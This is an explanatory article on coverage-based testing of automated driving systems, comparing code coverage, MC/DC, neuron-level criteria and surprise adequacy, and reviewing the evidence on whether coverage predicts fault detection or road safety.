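# Coverage-based testing of self-driving vehicles: what coverage criteria measure and whether they predict safety

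## What does it mean to test a self-driving vehicle for coverage?

Coverage-based testing is a way of deciding what to test and when to stop. Testers list the things that the tests should exercise, run the tests, and report the share of the list that at least one test exercised. The list might contain the lines of a program, the neurons of a neural network, or the kinds of junction a car will meet. The rule that produces the list is called a coverage criterion, the share is called the coverage, and the set of tests (images, recordings, simulations or real drives) is called the test suite. The method comes from software engineering, and papers applying it to self-driving vehicles became common only after 2015.

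The system under test is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, without a human driver, while engaged. Engineers usually describe an ADS as four consecutive stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Neural networks do much of the perception work and, increasingly, some of the rest. In some newer designs, one network does nearly all of it, from camera pixels to a planned path or a steering angle. Testers can check what one module passes to the next, for example whether perception detected the cyclist, but a single network has far fewer points where they can make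 such checks.

An ADS is designed to operate only within its operational design domain (ODD), a specified set of roads, weather, traffic and other conditions. An ODD might be the streets of one city, below 70 km/h, without snow. Even a narrow ODD contains more situations than anyone can test. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) describes the number of possible test inputs as effectively infinite and presents coverage criteria as a practical way to choose among them.

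The "V&V" in that title stands for verification and validation. In verification, engineers check whether the system meets its specification. In validation, they check whether the specification is right for the real road. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) gives the example of overtaking an over-wide vehicle. If nobody wrote a requirement about over-wide vehicles, a car can pass verification on every requirement it has and still do something dangerous when it comes up behind one.

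A fault is a defect in the system that can cause wrong behaviour. A failure is one observed case of wrong behaviour, such as a missed pedestrian or a collision. One fault can produce thousands of failures, or none for years if the conditions that trigger it don't occur. A defect in a neural network can't be traced to a line of code, so researchers often treat a group of similar mispredictions as one fault.

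### Coverage in ordinary software

For example, a three-line program might be specified to brake the car if there is an obstacle or a red light, but the programmer mistakenly typed "and" instead of "or".

```
if obstacle and red_light:
    brake()
record_speed()
```

Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that a test suite runs. One test with an obstacle and a red light runs all three lines, so statement coverage is 100%, and the car brakes as it should.

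Branch coverage (or decision coverage) is the share of decision outcomes that the test suite exercises. That one test exercised only the "yes" outcome of the first line, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test with a clear road and a green light raises it to 100%. The car correctly drives on in the new test, so both tests pass without revealing the fault.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the suite to show that each condition can change the decision while the other conditions stay the same. The testers now need one test with an obstacle at a green light and another with a red light on a clear road. In both tests, the car drives on when it should have braked. The fault, the word "and" in the code, causes a failure when the car hits the obstacle. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests under MC/DC, so this one needs at least three.

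If the specification should have mentioned pedestrians but didn't, no line of the program would deal with them, and full MC/DC coverage of these three lines would not reveal the omission. Hawkins and Alexander make the same point about the over-wide vehicle, that a list made from the parts of a system cannot include a part nobody built.

Any coverage figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that tests in the same class behave alike, so one test can stand for all the others that would cover the same item. The second is that variety exposes faults, so a suite spread over many classes will find more than a suite concentrated in a few. The first assumption fails even in the little program, where "obstacle at a green light" and "clear road at a green light" both take the "no" branch, but only the test with the obstacle exposes the fault. The problem is larger on the road. Hawkins and Alexander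 described each map in their simulation by three distances and divided each distance into six bands, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 classes. They chose the number of bands arbitrarily, and a great many different maps fall into any one class.

Software engineers also expect that adding a test will never lower coverage, that the order of the tests won't affect it, and that it has a known maximum, so they can tell when to stop. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that a prominent criterion for neural networks, proposed by Yuan and colleagues in 2023, violates all three expectations. The criterion uses the spread of neurons' outputs. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, at +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the first two are still in the suite. Yuan and colleagues'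 remedy was to ignore any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests at +5 and −5 run first, and 100 if they run last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the same tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%. A criterion that counts how many items on a fixed list have been covered has none of these problems.

### Does higher code coverage mean fewer missed faults?

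A high coverage figure suggests that the tests have tried more of the system's behaviour. It therefore also suggests that the system is less likely to contain undetected bugs, as Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) say of neural networks in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers have been checking this idea on ordinary software for decades and still disagree about it.

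The best-known sceptical result is from Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They took five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines and drew 31,000 random suites from the tests that the programs' developers had written. To grade each suite, they planted small defects in the code, such as a reversed condition or a deleted call, and counted how many of these "mutants" the suite caught. When they ignored suite size, coverage and detection mostly rose together. But a bigger suite covers more code and catches more mutants simply because it has more tests. When they compared only suites of equal size, the correlation fell to low to moderate. On their scale, 1 means that coverage ranks the suites exactly by how well they detect mutants, and 0 means that it doesn't help rank them. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlation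 fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful.

Stricter criteria didn't help, since statement coverage, branch coverage and a close relative of MC/DC put the suites in nearly the same order. The aviation standard DO-178B requires full MC/DC coverage for the most critical aircraft software, and Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore suggested that this requirement may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. They advised treating low coverage as a sign that a suite may well be inadequate, but not taking high coverage to mean that it is good.

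Six years later, Holmes and seven co-authors published the main reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that developers write tests to exercise some behaviour, not to reach a set number of tests, so coverage and suite size rise together. Holding size fixed removes most of the variation in coverage, so the correlation has to shrink however strongly coverage and fault detection are really related.

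They also found a statistical ceiling that earlier researchers had overlooked. If the outcome is a plain yes or no (did this suite catch this fault?), its correlation with a normally distributed score cannot reach 1. The maximum is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where p is the share of suites that catch the fault and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. At p = 0.5 the maximum is about 0.8. At p = 0.1 or 0.9 it is 0.58, so a perfect relationship would look like a middling one. For one fault in their data, 23 of the 6,068 available tests catch it. A random tenth of the tests therefore catches it about 91% of the time, and the ceiling is 0.56. This criticism applies most directly to a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which graded suites on single real faults. It does less damage to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who graded each suite by the share of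 mutants it caught. The objection about fixing suite size applies to both.

Chen and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison on 231 real faults from open-source Java programs. They built test suites by drawing tests at random and keeping only those that raised coverage, then compared them with random suites of the same size. The coverage-guided suites were more likely to detect the fault. But when they took suites that already detected a fault and reduced them to smaller ones with full coverage, the smaller suites were considerably less likely to detect it. Coverage was therefore a decent guide for choosing which test to add next, but a poor reason for removing tests.

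Newer work hasn't settled whether coverage predicts how well tests find bugs, and the answer seems to depend on who writes the tests and why. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the older experiments on 101,123 tests written by eleven 2025-generation language models. Suite size hardly mattered, unlike before. When the models wrote tests from correct code to catch future mistakes, coverage helped distinguish better models from worse ones, but among suites from a single model its correlation with real-bug detection was typically below 0.2. Coverage was unreliable when the code might already contain the bug, which is closer to the situation of someone testing a new ADS.

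There is less evidence from software in use. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises work by Kochhar and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between a project's code coverage and the number of bugs found after release. Two earlier case studies by Mockus and colleagues found fewer such bugs where coverage was higher. It is also unclear whether coverage reduces bugs, since careful teams may simply have both good coverage and few bugs. Schulte, Fraser and Herbold (2026) point out in *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* that past studies report only correlations. They have registered a plan to estimate the causal effect in 20 large JavaScript and TypeScript projects but have not yet reported results.

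### Why code coverage fails on a neural network

All of that concerns programs whose logic a person wrote. A neural network's logic is in its weights, which are numbers set by training. The network is made of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. The code that does this arithmetic is short, and it runs in much the same way whether the image shows an empty road or a child.

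*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a network modelled on Nvidia's DAVE-2, which steers from camera images. The network correctly turned left on one image of a bend, but on a slightly darker version of the same image it turned right, towards the guardrail. A report on which lines of code had run would not have helped anybody anticipate this error.

They also ran ten randomly picked test inputs through each of 15 networks and measured code coverage, the share of lines of Python code that ran, and neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold for at least one input. They set the threshold at 0.75 and rescaled the outputs where layers had different ranges. Code coverage was 100% for every network. Neuron coverage was below 34% for all 15, and was 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.9% for the three driving networks.

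Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage measures test thoroughness significantly better than code coverage, but the comparison shows only that neuron coverage can still rise after code coverage has reached its maximum. Code coverage gets there almost at once, so it cannot distinguish a suite of ten images from one of ten million. Neuron coverage still has room to rise after ten images, but this does not show that it is related to faults. The low neuron coverage percentages also depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as covered, since a higher threshold leaves fewer neurons covered.

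### What goes on the list for a vehicle

Most early work on vehicles measured coverage of something other than neurons. Tahir and Alexander searched for papers up to August 2019 and narrowed the initial 125 to 26 that applied some form of coverage to self-driving vehicles or other autonomous systems. They sorted these into requirements coverage (12 papers), scenario coverage (8) and situation coverage (6). The sorting took some interpretation because the use of a coverage criterion was only implicit in 12 of the 26 papers. The table adds the neural-network criteria, which their scheme leaves out.

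| Family | What is on the list | One item, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements coverage | The requirements that engineers have identified | Stop behind the line at a red light |
| Scenario coverage | Defined stretches of driving, including how the other road users move over time | The car ahead changes lane, then brakes |
| Situation coverage | Defined starting situations, with the course of events left open | A T-junction with a parked van and an oncoming car |
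| Neural-network coverage | Neurons, or ranges and patterns of their activations | One neuron in the fourth layer exceeds its threshold |

The difference between a scenario and a situation matters when the car does something unexpected. A scenario in this sense is a script, so if the ADS brakes earlier than the script's author foresaw, the remaining events may no longer make sense. Hawkins and Alexander argue that much of the interesting behaviour happens once the vehicle has left the nominal course and has to cope. In a situation, the tester fixes only the start and the rules by which the other road users react. This makes the denominator much vaguer, because situation coverage is meant to be a proportion of all the situations the software could conceivably meet, and nobody has a list of those. In practice, testers cover whatever situations they managed to define. They may well forget some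 of the same things the developers forgot, though Hawkins and Alexander think this is less likely, because describing the world is a different exercise from designing a car.

Of the 26 papers, 23 used only simulation, one used only hardware and two used both. Tahir and Alexander describe the simulations as generally low in fidelity.

### Three meanings of "predicts safety"

The claim that coverage predicts safety can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence.

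The most modest claim is that coverage can guide a search. A test generator that keeps tests that raise coverage should find more failures than one that picks tests at random with the same time and computing power. Chen and colleagues' comparison of coverage-guided and random test suites provides evidence of this kind for Java programs.

A stronger claim is that coverage can rank finished test suites, so that the suite with higher coverage reveals more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes tested this claim, and a manager who uses coverage to choose between two suppliers' test sets relies on it. It could be false even if coverage is good at guiding a search for failures. A generator guided by coverage might find many failures by producing strange images, even if higher coverage doesn't predict more faults revealed among suites of ordinary road images.

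The public needs to know whether higher coverage predicts less harm, such as whether a vehicle whose tests reached 95% coverage will injure fewer people per million kilometres than one whose tests reached 80%. The closest evidence from ordinary software, on whether coverage predicts bugs after release, is disputed. For a vehicle, the prediction also depends on whether the developers fixed the problems the tests found, how severe the consequences of each remaining failure are, and how often each situation occurs in real driving (exposure). A simple coverage figure includes none of these. It counts an untested left turn across traffic and an untested encounter with an over-wide tractor as one missing item each, though a city car may make the left turn fifty times a day and meet the tractor once a year.

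## What do criteria that count neurons measure?

To calculate coverage under a neural-network criterion, testers run each image through the network, record every neuron's activation, and use a rule to decide which items the image has covered. The criteria differ only in this rule, so one small invented example can illustrate most of them.

The network has six rectified linear unit (ReLU) neurons in two layers of three. The test suite is three road images. The table also gives each neuron's lowest and highest activation over the training images, because some criteria require these values.

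| Neuron | Layer | Training range | Dry road at noon | Bend at dusk | Wet road at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 to 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| E | 2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| F | 2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017. For a test suite T and a threshold t, it is

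NC(T, t) = (neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (all neurons)

At a threshold of 0, the three images cover every neuron except F, so coverage is 5/6, or 83%. The tester should look for an image that activates F. At a threshold of 0.75, the images cover only A, B and E, so coverage is 50%. The tester then also needs images that activate C and D more strongly.

The threshold also treats the layers unequally. At 0.75, coverage is 67% in the first layer and 33% in the second, largely because the second layer's activations are on a smaller scale. Pei and colleagues dealt with differences in scale by stretching each layer's activations, separately for each image, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

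scaled activation = (activation − lowest in layer) / (highest in layer − lowest in layer)

With this scaling, the same three images at the same threshold cover 67% of the neurons instead of 50%. The extra neuron is D. Its activation never exceeds 0.5, but it is the highest in its layer on the first image, so scaling raises it to 1. The same happens on the second image, where its activation is only 0.3.

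Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, criticise the scaling because a scaled value means something different for each image and hides how strongly the neuron responded. They also object to using one threshold for every neuron, since a neuron whose outputs are always small may not reach it on any input.

Another problem is that neuron coverage doesn't require neurons to be active together. Pei and colleagues justify the criterion with a simplified network that tells faces from cars, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to red. Few random photographs contain a red nose, so if the network classified a clown as a car, ordinary testing would probably miss the error. But testing for neuron coverage could miss it too, because a photograph of a pale face and another of a red car would cover both neurons.

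### Ranges, extremes and rankings

Ma and colleagues replaced the single threshold with each neuron's own training range. They call the inside of the range the major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region, and argue that faults can lie in either. Three of their criteria use these regions:

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections. KMNC(T, k) = (sections that at least one test reaches, added up over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons).
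- Boundary coverage counts both ends of the range. NBC(T) = (neurons that exceed their training maximum + neurons that fall below their training minimum) / (2 × number of neurons).
- Strong-activation coverage counts only the upper end. SNAC(T) = (neurons that exceed their training maximum) / (number of neurons).

Another criterion, top-k coverage, compares neurons within a layer. TKNC(T, k) is the fraction of all neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test in T.

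With k = 4, the sections for neuron A are 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Its three activations fall in the fourth, second and fourth sections, so the suite covers two of A's sections. It covers 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1 sections for B to F, which brings the total to 11 out of 24, or 46%. F contributes a section because its activation of 0 lies inside its range, although F is uncovered under neuron coverage.

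Three images can reach at most three sections of any neuron, so this suite could not have scored above 75%. Ma and colleagues' measurements had a similar limit. They ran 5,000 photographs through two large image classifiers with k set at 10,000, so coverage could not exceed 50%. Coverage was 13.5% for VGG-19 and 22.8% for ResNet-50. Lowering k to 1,000 raised it to 32.2% and 43.0% with the same photographs.

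Only E leaves its training range, reaching 0.9 on the wet road. Strong-activation coverage is therefore 1/6 and boundary coverage 1/12. Boundary coverage can't exceed 50% for this network, because every training minimum is zero and a ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero. Ma and colleagues found higher strong-activation coverage than boundary coverage in most of their measurements, and they suggest ReLU is the likely reason.

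Neuron A is the most active in its layer on all three images, while D and E are each the most active in the second layer on at least one image, so top-1 coverage is 3/6. It is higher in the second layer than in the first, the reverse of the result for neuron coverage.

| Criterion | Coverage | What the tester would look for next |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 83% | An image that activates F |
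| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 50% | Images that activate C, D and F more strongly |
| k-multisection, k = 4 | 46% | Images that reach missing sections, such as one that brings A below 1 |
| Boundary | 8% | Images that push neurons outside their training range |
| Strong-activation | 17% | Images that push A, B, C, D or F above their training maximum |
| Top-1 | 50% | An image on which B or C leads its layer, or F does |

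The choice of criterion therefore affects which images a tester collects as well as the coverage score. A tester using k-multisection coverage would collect variations on ordinary driving images, while one using boundary coverage would collect images unlike the training data. Some of those will be rare road scenes and others will be corrupted pictures.

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the different combinations of leading neurons across all layers. The example has two, A with D and A with E. On the 5,000 photographs, VGG-19 produced 4,999 different patterns even at k = 1, so in a large network counting patterns is almost the same as counting images.

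### Pairs of neurons

All of these criteria except the pattern count apply to one neuron at a time. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC, which tests each condition's separate effect on a decision, by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. The items on the list are pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, so the example has 3 × 3 = 9 items between its two layers.

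Covering a pair takes two tests. A neuron is "off" if its sum is negative, so that ReLU replaces it with zero, and "on" otherwise. (All the zeros in the example stand for negative sums.) In sign-sign coverage, two images cover a pair if they meet three conditions:

1. The first neuron switches between on and off.
2. Every other neuron in the first neuron's layer stays as it was.
3. The second neuron also switches.

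Between the dry road and the wet road, C switches on while A and B stay on, and E switches on in the next layer, so these two images cover the pair C–E. The other two comparisons cover no pairs. Between the bend and the wet road, C is again the only first-layer neuron that switches, but no second-layer neuron switches. Between the dry road and the bend, no first-layer neuron switches. Sign-sign coverage is therefore 1/9, or 11%. To cover a pair that starts with A, the tester must find two images between which A switches but B and C do not, which could be difficult because A is on in every image so far.

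Sun and colleagues' other three criteria replace one or both switches with a large change in value, and the tester decides what counts as large.

- Value-sign coverage: no neuron in the first layer switches, but one changes a lot, and a neuron in the second layer switches. From the dry road to the bend, A halves and E switches on.
- Sign-value coverage: one neuron in the first layer switches alone, and a neuron in the second layer changes a lot without switching. From the bend to the wet road, C switches on and E rises from 0.25 to 0.9.
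- Value-value coverage: both neurons change a lot and neither switches. The rest of the first layer must not switch either.

Sun and colleagues overstate what sign-sign coverage shows when they say it provides evidence that the first neuron independently affects the second. The other neurons in the first neuron's layer must each stay on or stay off, but their values can otherwise change freely. In Sun and colleagues' worked example, the second neuron's sum falls from 0.8 to −14 as the first neuron's output falls from 0.4 to 0. The first neuron accounts for only 0.8 of that drop. The other 14 comes from another neuron in that layer, which counts as on throughout but whose output rises from 0 to 2 and is multiplied by a weight of −7. If only the first neuron had changed, the second neuron's sum would have been zero, which their definition counts as on, so the second neuron wouldn't have switched.

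### Too easy or too hard to cover

A criterion that almost any test suite satisfies can't help testers decide when to stop. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 is nearly that easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites experiments by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron.

Coverage rises quickly while tests cover the commonly active neurons, and then slows down. If a neuron is active on a share p of images, the probability that none of n random images activates it is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 25 images, a neuron that is active on one image in ten has a 93% chance of being covered, compared with 22% for a neuron active on one image in a hundred. Raising the activation threshold makes neurons active on fewer images, so coverage rises more slowly.

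At a threshold of 0, Sekhon and Fleming reached 100% neuron coverage on LeNet-1, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with two generated inputs. They still found many inputs afterwards that exposed wrong behaviour. But coverage does not rise this quickly on every network. At the same threshold, ten random inputs covered an average of 30.5% of neurons across LeNet-1 and two larger versions of it.

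In the 2019 version of *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues tested whether coverage reflects the variety of the test inputs. When they ran only images of the digit 0 through ten digit-reading networks, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage (with k = 2) were already above 90%. Sign-sign coverage started low and rose steadily as they added the other nine digits. However, they added all the images of each new digit, so the test suite grew in both size and variety, and either could have caused the rise.

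MC/DC can also be too easy to satisfy. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) argues that applying MC/DC directly to a neural network gives a target that is either trivial or nearly impossible to meet, depending on the activation function. Some activation functions, such as the inverse tangent and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), are smooth curves calculated the same way for every input. Because the calculation contains no "if", there is no branch to test, and a single test satisfies MC/DC.

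A ReLU neuron does contain an "if", because it outputs zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Each neuron therefore doubles the number of possible branch combinations. The six-neuron example has 2⁶ = 64. One of the small digit-reading networks that Sun and colleagues tested has 260 neurons in its hidden layers (those between input and output), which gives 2²⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁸, combinations. No test suite could cover more than a negligible share of these.

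This exponential count applies only if testers must try every combination, which MC/DC doesn't require for ordinary code. Sun and colleagues instead list only pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. The 260 neurons are in layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47, which gives 78 × 62 + 62 × 73 + 73 × 47 = 12,793 pairs. They describe the resulting criterion as demanding, because a handful of images won't satisfy it, but still possible to compute.

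To find the tests, they use the fact that a ReLU network becomes a set of linear equations once you fix which neurons are on and which are off. A standard method called linear programming can then search for the image closest to an existing one that produces the required switches. Each search took less than a second on average in their timing experiments. On ten small networks, their tests reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage.

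This works well for small ReLU networks. Linear programming doesn't work for tanh networks or very large ones, so Sun and colleagues offer a gradient search for those, which adjusts an image step by step and may miss a solution that exists. For VGG16, a large image classifier, they also grouped neurons and sampled 2,000 pairs of groups instead of trying to cover them all. In practice, their criteria are therefore much less demanding on networks as large as those a self-driving vehicle might use.

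### One test set, many coverage figures

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that calculates all these families of criteria together. The researchers ran it on networks for digits and small photographs, and on TinyTaxiNet, which helps an aircraft taxi. This network takes a runway image of 8 × 16 pixels and estimates how far the aircraft's nose is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. Its test set has 7,386 images. The table shows percentages for three of the networks, each on its own standard test set.

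| Criterion | LeNet-5 (digits) | ResNet20 (photographs) | TinyTaxiNet (runways) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 96.12 | 100.00 | 67.65 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 74.03 | 99.16 | 61.76 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 67.05 | 13.99 | 52.94 |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 90.70 | 98.75 | 62.35 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 59.10 | 71.16 | 43.54 |
| Strong-activation | 1.16 | 6.46 | 3.21 |
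| Boundary | 0.58 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Sign-sign | 10.62 | 24.66 | 27.60 |
| Value-value | 15.23 | 99.63 | 46.88 |

The runway test set's neuron coverage ranges from 2% to 68%, depending on the threshold. Changing the threshold can also reverse a comparison between networks. Neuron coverage is far higher for ResNet20 than for TinyTaxiNet at a threshold of 0.5, but far lower at 0.75. A reader could learn very little from a company's report of "99% neuron coverage" if it left out the threshold.

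Usman and colleagues report that top-k coverage for LeNet-1 falls from 88.57% at k = 10 to 1% at k = 1,000. Under Ma and colleagues' definition, raising k can never lower coverage, so the tool seems to have calculated something else.

Usman and colleagues interpret the lower k-multisection and neuron coverage on TinyTaxiNet as a sign that its simulated test images may not have exercised the network enough. They may be right, but about a third of the neurons never activated on any test image, and some of those may not activate on any runway image. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that when no test covers a neuron, either the network doesn't need that neuron or the tests are inadequate. A tester can't determine from the coverage figure which explanation is correct.

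Usman and colleagues also repeated the check on variety with suites of a fixed size, each with 800 images of between one and ten different digits. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was 100% for every suite. Most of the other criteria scored the suite with all ten digits highest. This is better evidence than Sun and colleagues' growing suites provide. But sign-sign coverage was 0% for every suite, probably because they applied it to whole groups of neurons. Every neuron in one group then has to switch while every other neuron in the layer stays the same, and two ordinary images will rarely differ like this.

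### A neuron has no specification

A deeper problem with all these criteria is that testers can satisfy them without checking any requirement. In the braking program, the programmer gave the condition "red_light" a meaning, and a requirement states what the car should do when it is true. When a test exercises that condition, the tester can check the result against the requirement. But nobody specified what neuron F should respond to, or what the car should do when it activates. Testers who cover F still need a separate way to decide whether the network's output was right, and Sun and colleagues say that their criteria ignore the expected outputs.

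In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) made this objection to Sun and colleagues' criteria in particular. They argued that the conditions in ordinary MC/DC describe scenarios, because each condition divides the possible inputs in a way that matters for the task. Developers can't force a neuron to have a particular meaning, and can only try to work out what it responds to after training. Cheng and colleagues therefore thought that coverage of a network's internal structure was less likely to bring direct benefits, and proposed projection coverage, which counts combinations of road conditions instead.

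Sun and colleagues justify their criteria partly by the idea that neurons in deeper layers represent more complex features of the image, built from simpler ones in earlier layers. If so, testing how neurons in one layer affect those in the next would test how the network combines features. The argument would be stronger if engineers could say which features the neurons represent. Safety standards for ordinary software combine test coverage with traceability, which means that engineers can link each piece of code to a requirement. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues had recommended in 2017 that engineers link neurons to features in the same way, but they managed this only partially in their own case study.

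They also recommended dropping MC/DC for neural networks and checking requirements directly. Their case study was a network that suggests motorway manoeuvres, and the requirement was that it must never suggest moving left at high speed when there is a vehicle on the left. For a version labelled 4 × 60, they proved in about three hours of computing that the suggested sideways speed could never exceed 3 m/s in that situation. This result is much more useful than a coverage percentage, but the network was tiny, and "never move left quickly into another vehicle" is far easier to write as a formula than "recognise every pedestrian".

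Researchers have since added more criteria, including surprise coverage, which compares tests with the training data, and Yuan and colleagues' NLC, which is based on the spread of neurons' outputs. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers published up to April 2025. Their list of open problems still includes how structural coverage relates to what testers want to find out.

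## What do criteria based on training data and image features measure?

Neuron criteria count how many neurons a test suite has pushed past some threshold. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed instead measuring surprise, which is how far the network's response to a test image is from its responses to the training data. This distance may be a better clue to where the network will fail. They argue that a good test suite should range from images very like the training data to images quite unlike it, but not so unlike it that they are irrelevant to the task.

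### How to calculate surprise

Testers first run the training images through the network and record each image's activations in a chosen layer as a list of numbers, called an activation trace. They then record the trace of a test image and measure how far it is from the training traces. There are three main ways to calculate this distance.

- **Likelihood.** Testers place a small bell-shaped curve K over each of the N training traces and average the curves. This gives a density f(x) = (1/N) Σ K(trace of x − trace of training image i), which is high where training traces are common. The surprise is −log f(x), so each tenfold drop in density adds about 2.3.
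- **Nearest neighbour.** Testers find the closest training trace that the network put in the same class as the test image. They divide the distance to it by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in another class. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.5, the surprise is 0.6. This works only for networks that sort inputs into classes, so it can't be used for a steering angle.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** Testers measure the distance from the average training trace, scaled by how much the traces usually vary in that direction. The formula is √((a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ)), where a is the test's trace, μ is the average trace and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how the neurons vary singly and together.

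Neurons D and E of the six-neuron network from the previous section are enough to illustrate the Mahalanobis version. In this example, D averages 0.4 and E averages 0.2 over the training images, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. The surprise is then the ordinary distance from the average, measured in standard deviations.

| Image | D | E | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
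| Dry road at noon | 0.5 | 0 | √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12 |
| Bend at dusk | 0.3 | 0.25 | √(0.5² + 0.25²) = 0.56 |
| Wet road at night | 0.1 | 0.9 | √(1.5² + 3.5²) = 3.81 |

To turn these values into surprise coverage, testers choose an upper bound, divide the range from zero to the bound into equal buckets, and calculate the share of buckets that contain at least one test. The bound is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum. With buckets of width 1, the same three images give very different results:

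| Upper bound | Buckets | Buckets filled | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |

With a bound of 2, the suite scores 100%, even though its most surprising image, the wet road, falls outside the range and isn't counted. If the bound is 8, the tester has to look for images that may not exist on any road. Kim and colleagues chose the bounds by hand in 2018. For the likelihood version, they used 2,000 for a digit classifier, 150 for the DAVE-2 steering network and 5 for another steering network, Chauffeur. They divided each range into 1,000 buckets, and since an image falls into only one bucket, a suite needed at least 1,000 images to reach 100%.

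### Surprising images and surprise coverage

There is good evidence that driving networks do worse on surprising images. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) describes work with Hyundai on a network that labels every pixel of a road image as road, lane marking, vehicle and so on. It introduced the Mahalanobis version because the likelihood version, which compares each test with every stored training trace, could process only 249 pixels a second. The Mahalanobis version processed 54,980 pixels a second and ranked the images almost identically.

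The study compared surprise on 2,186 test images with how well the regions marked by the network overlapped those drawn by people. The correlations for lanes, road markings, road surface and vehicles were between −0.46 and −0.72, so the network tended to do worse on more surprising images. The most surprising images showed complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night. If Hyundai had skipped labelling the least surprising half of the images, fewer than 5% of those skipped would have had an overlap below 50% for vehicles, lanes or road markings.

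This is evidence for using surprise to rank images, which is different from using surprise coverage to judge a test suite. Surprise coverage counts low-surprise and high-surprise buckets equally. Once one image has filled a bucket, a hundred failures in the same bucket don't raise coverage.

The evidence for surprise coverage itself is weaker. In the 2018 experiments, Kim and colleagues added artificially altered images to DAVE-2's test set in three batches of 700. Coverage rose from 30% to 42% with the first batch, didn't change with the second and reached 76% with the third. But each batch also made the suite larger, so these results don't separate the effect of variety from that of size. They also retrained DAVE-2 on sets of 100 altered images drawn from four ranges of surprise, some wider than others. The widest range should have helped most if a wide range makes a suite good, but it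 was never the best for DAVE-2 and was the worst for images with altered lighting. It did better with image classifiers, and came first in 13 of the 23 comparisons overall.

The choice of layer can matter greatly. On the digit classifier, the researchers used likelihood-based surprise to detect one type of adversarial example (an input altered slightly to make the network get it wrong). On a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing, the detector scored over 99% with any of three earlier layers but 38% with the last hidden layer, where the altered images looked less surprising than the ordinary ones.

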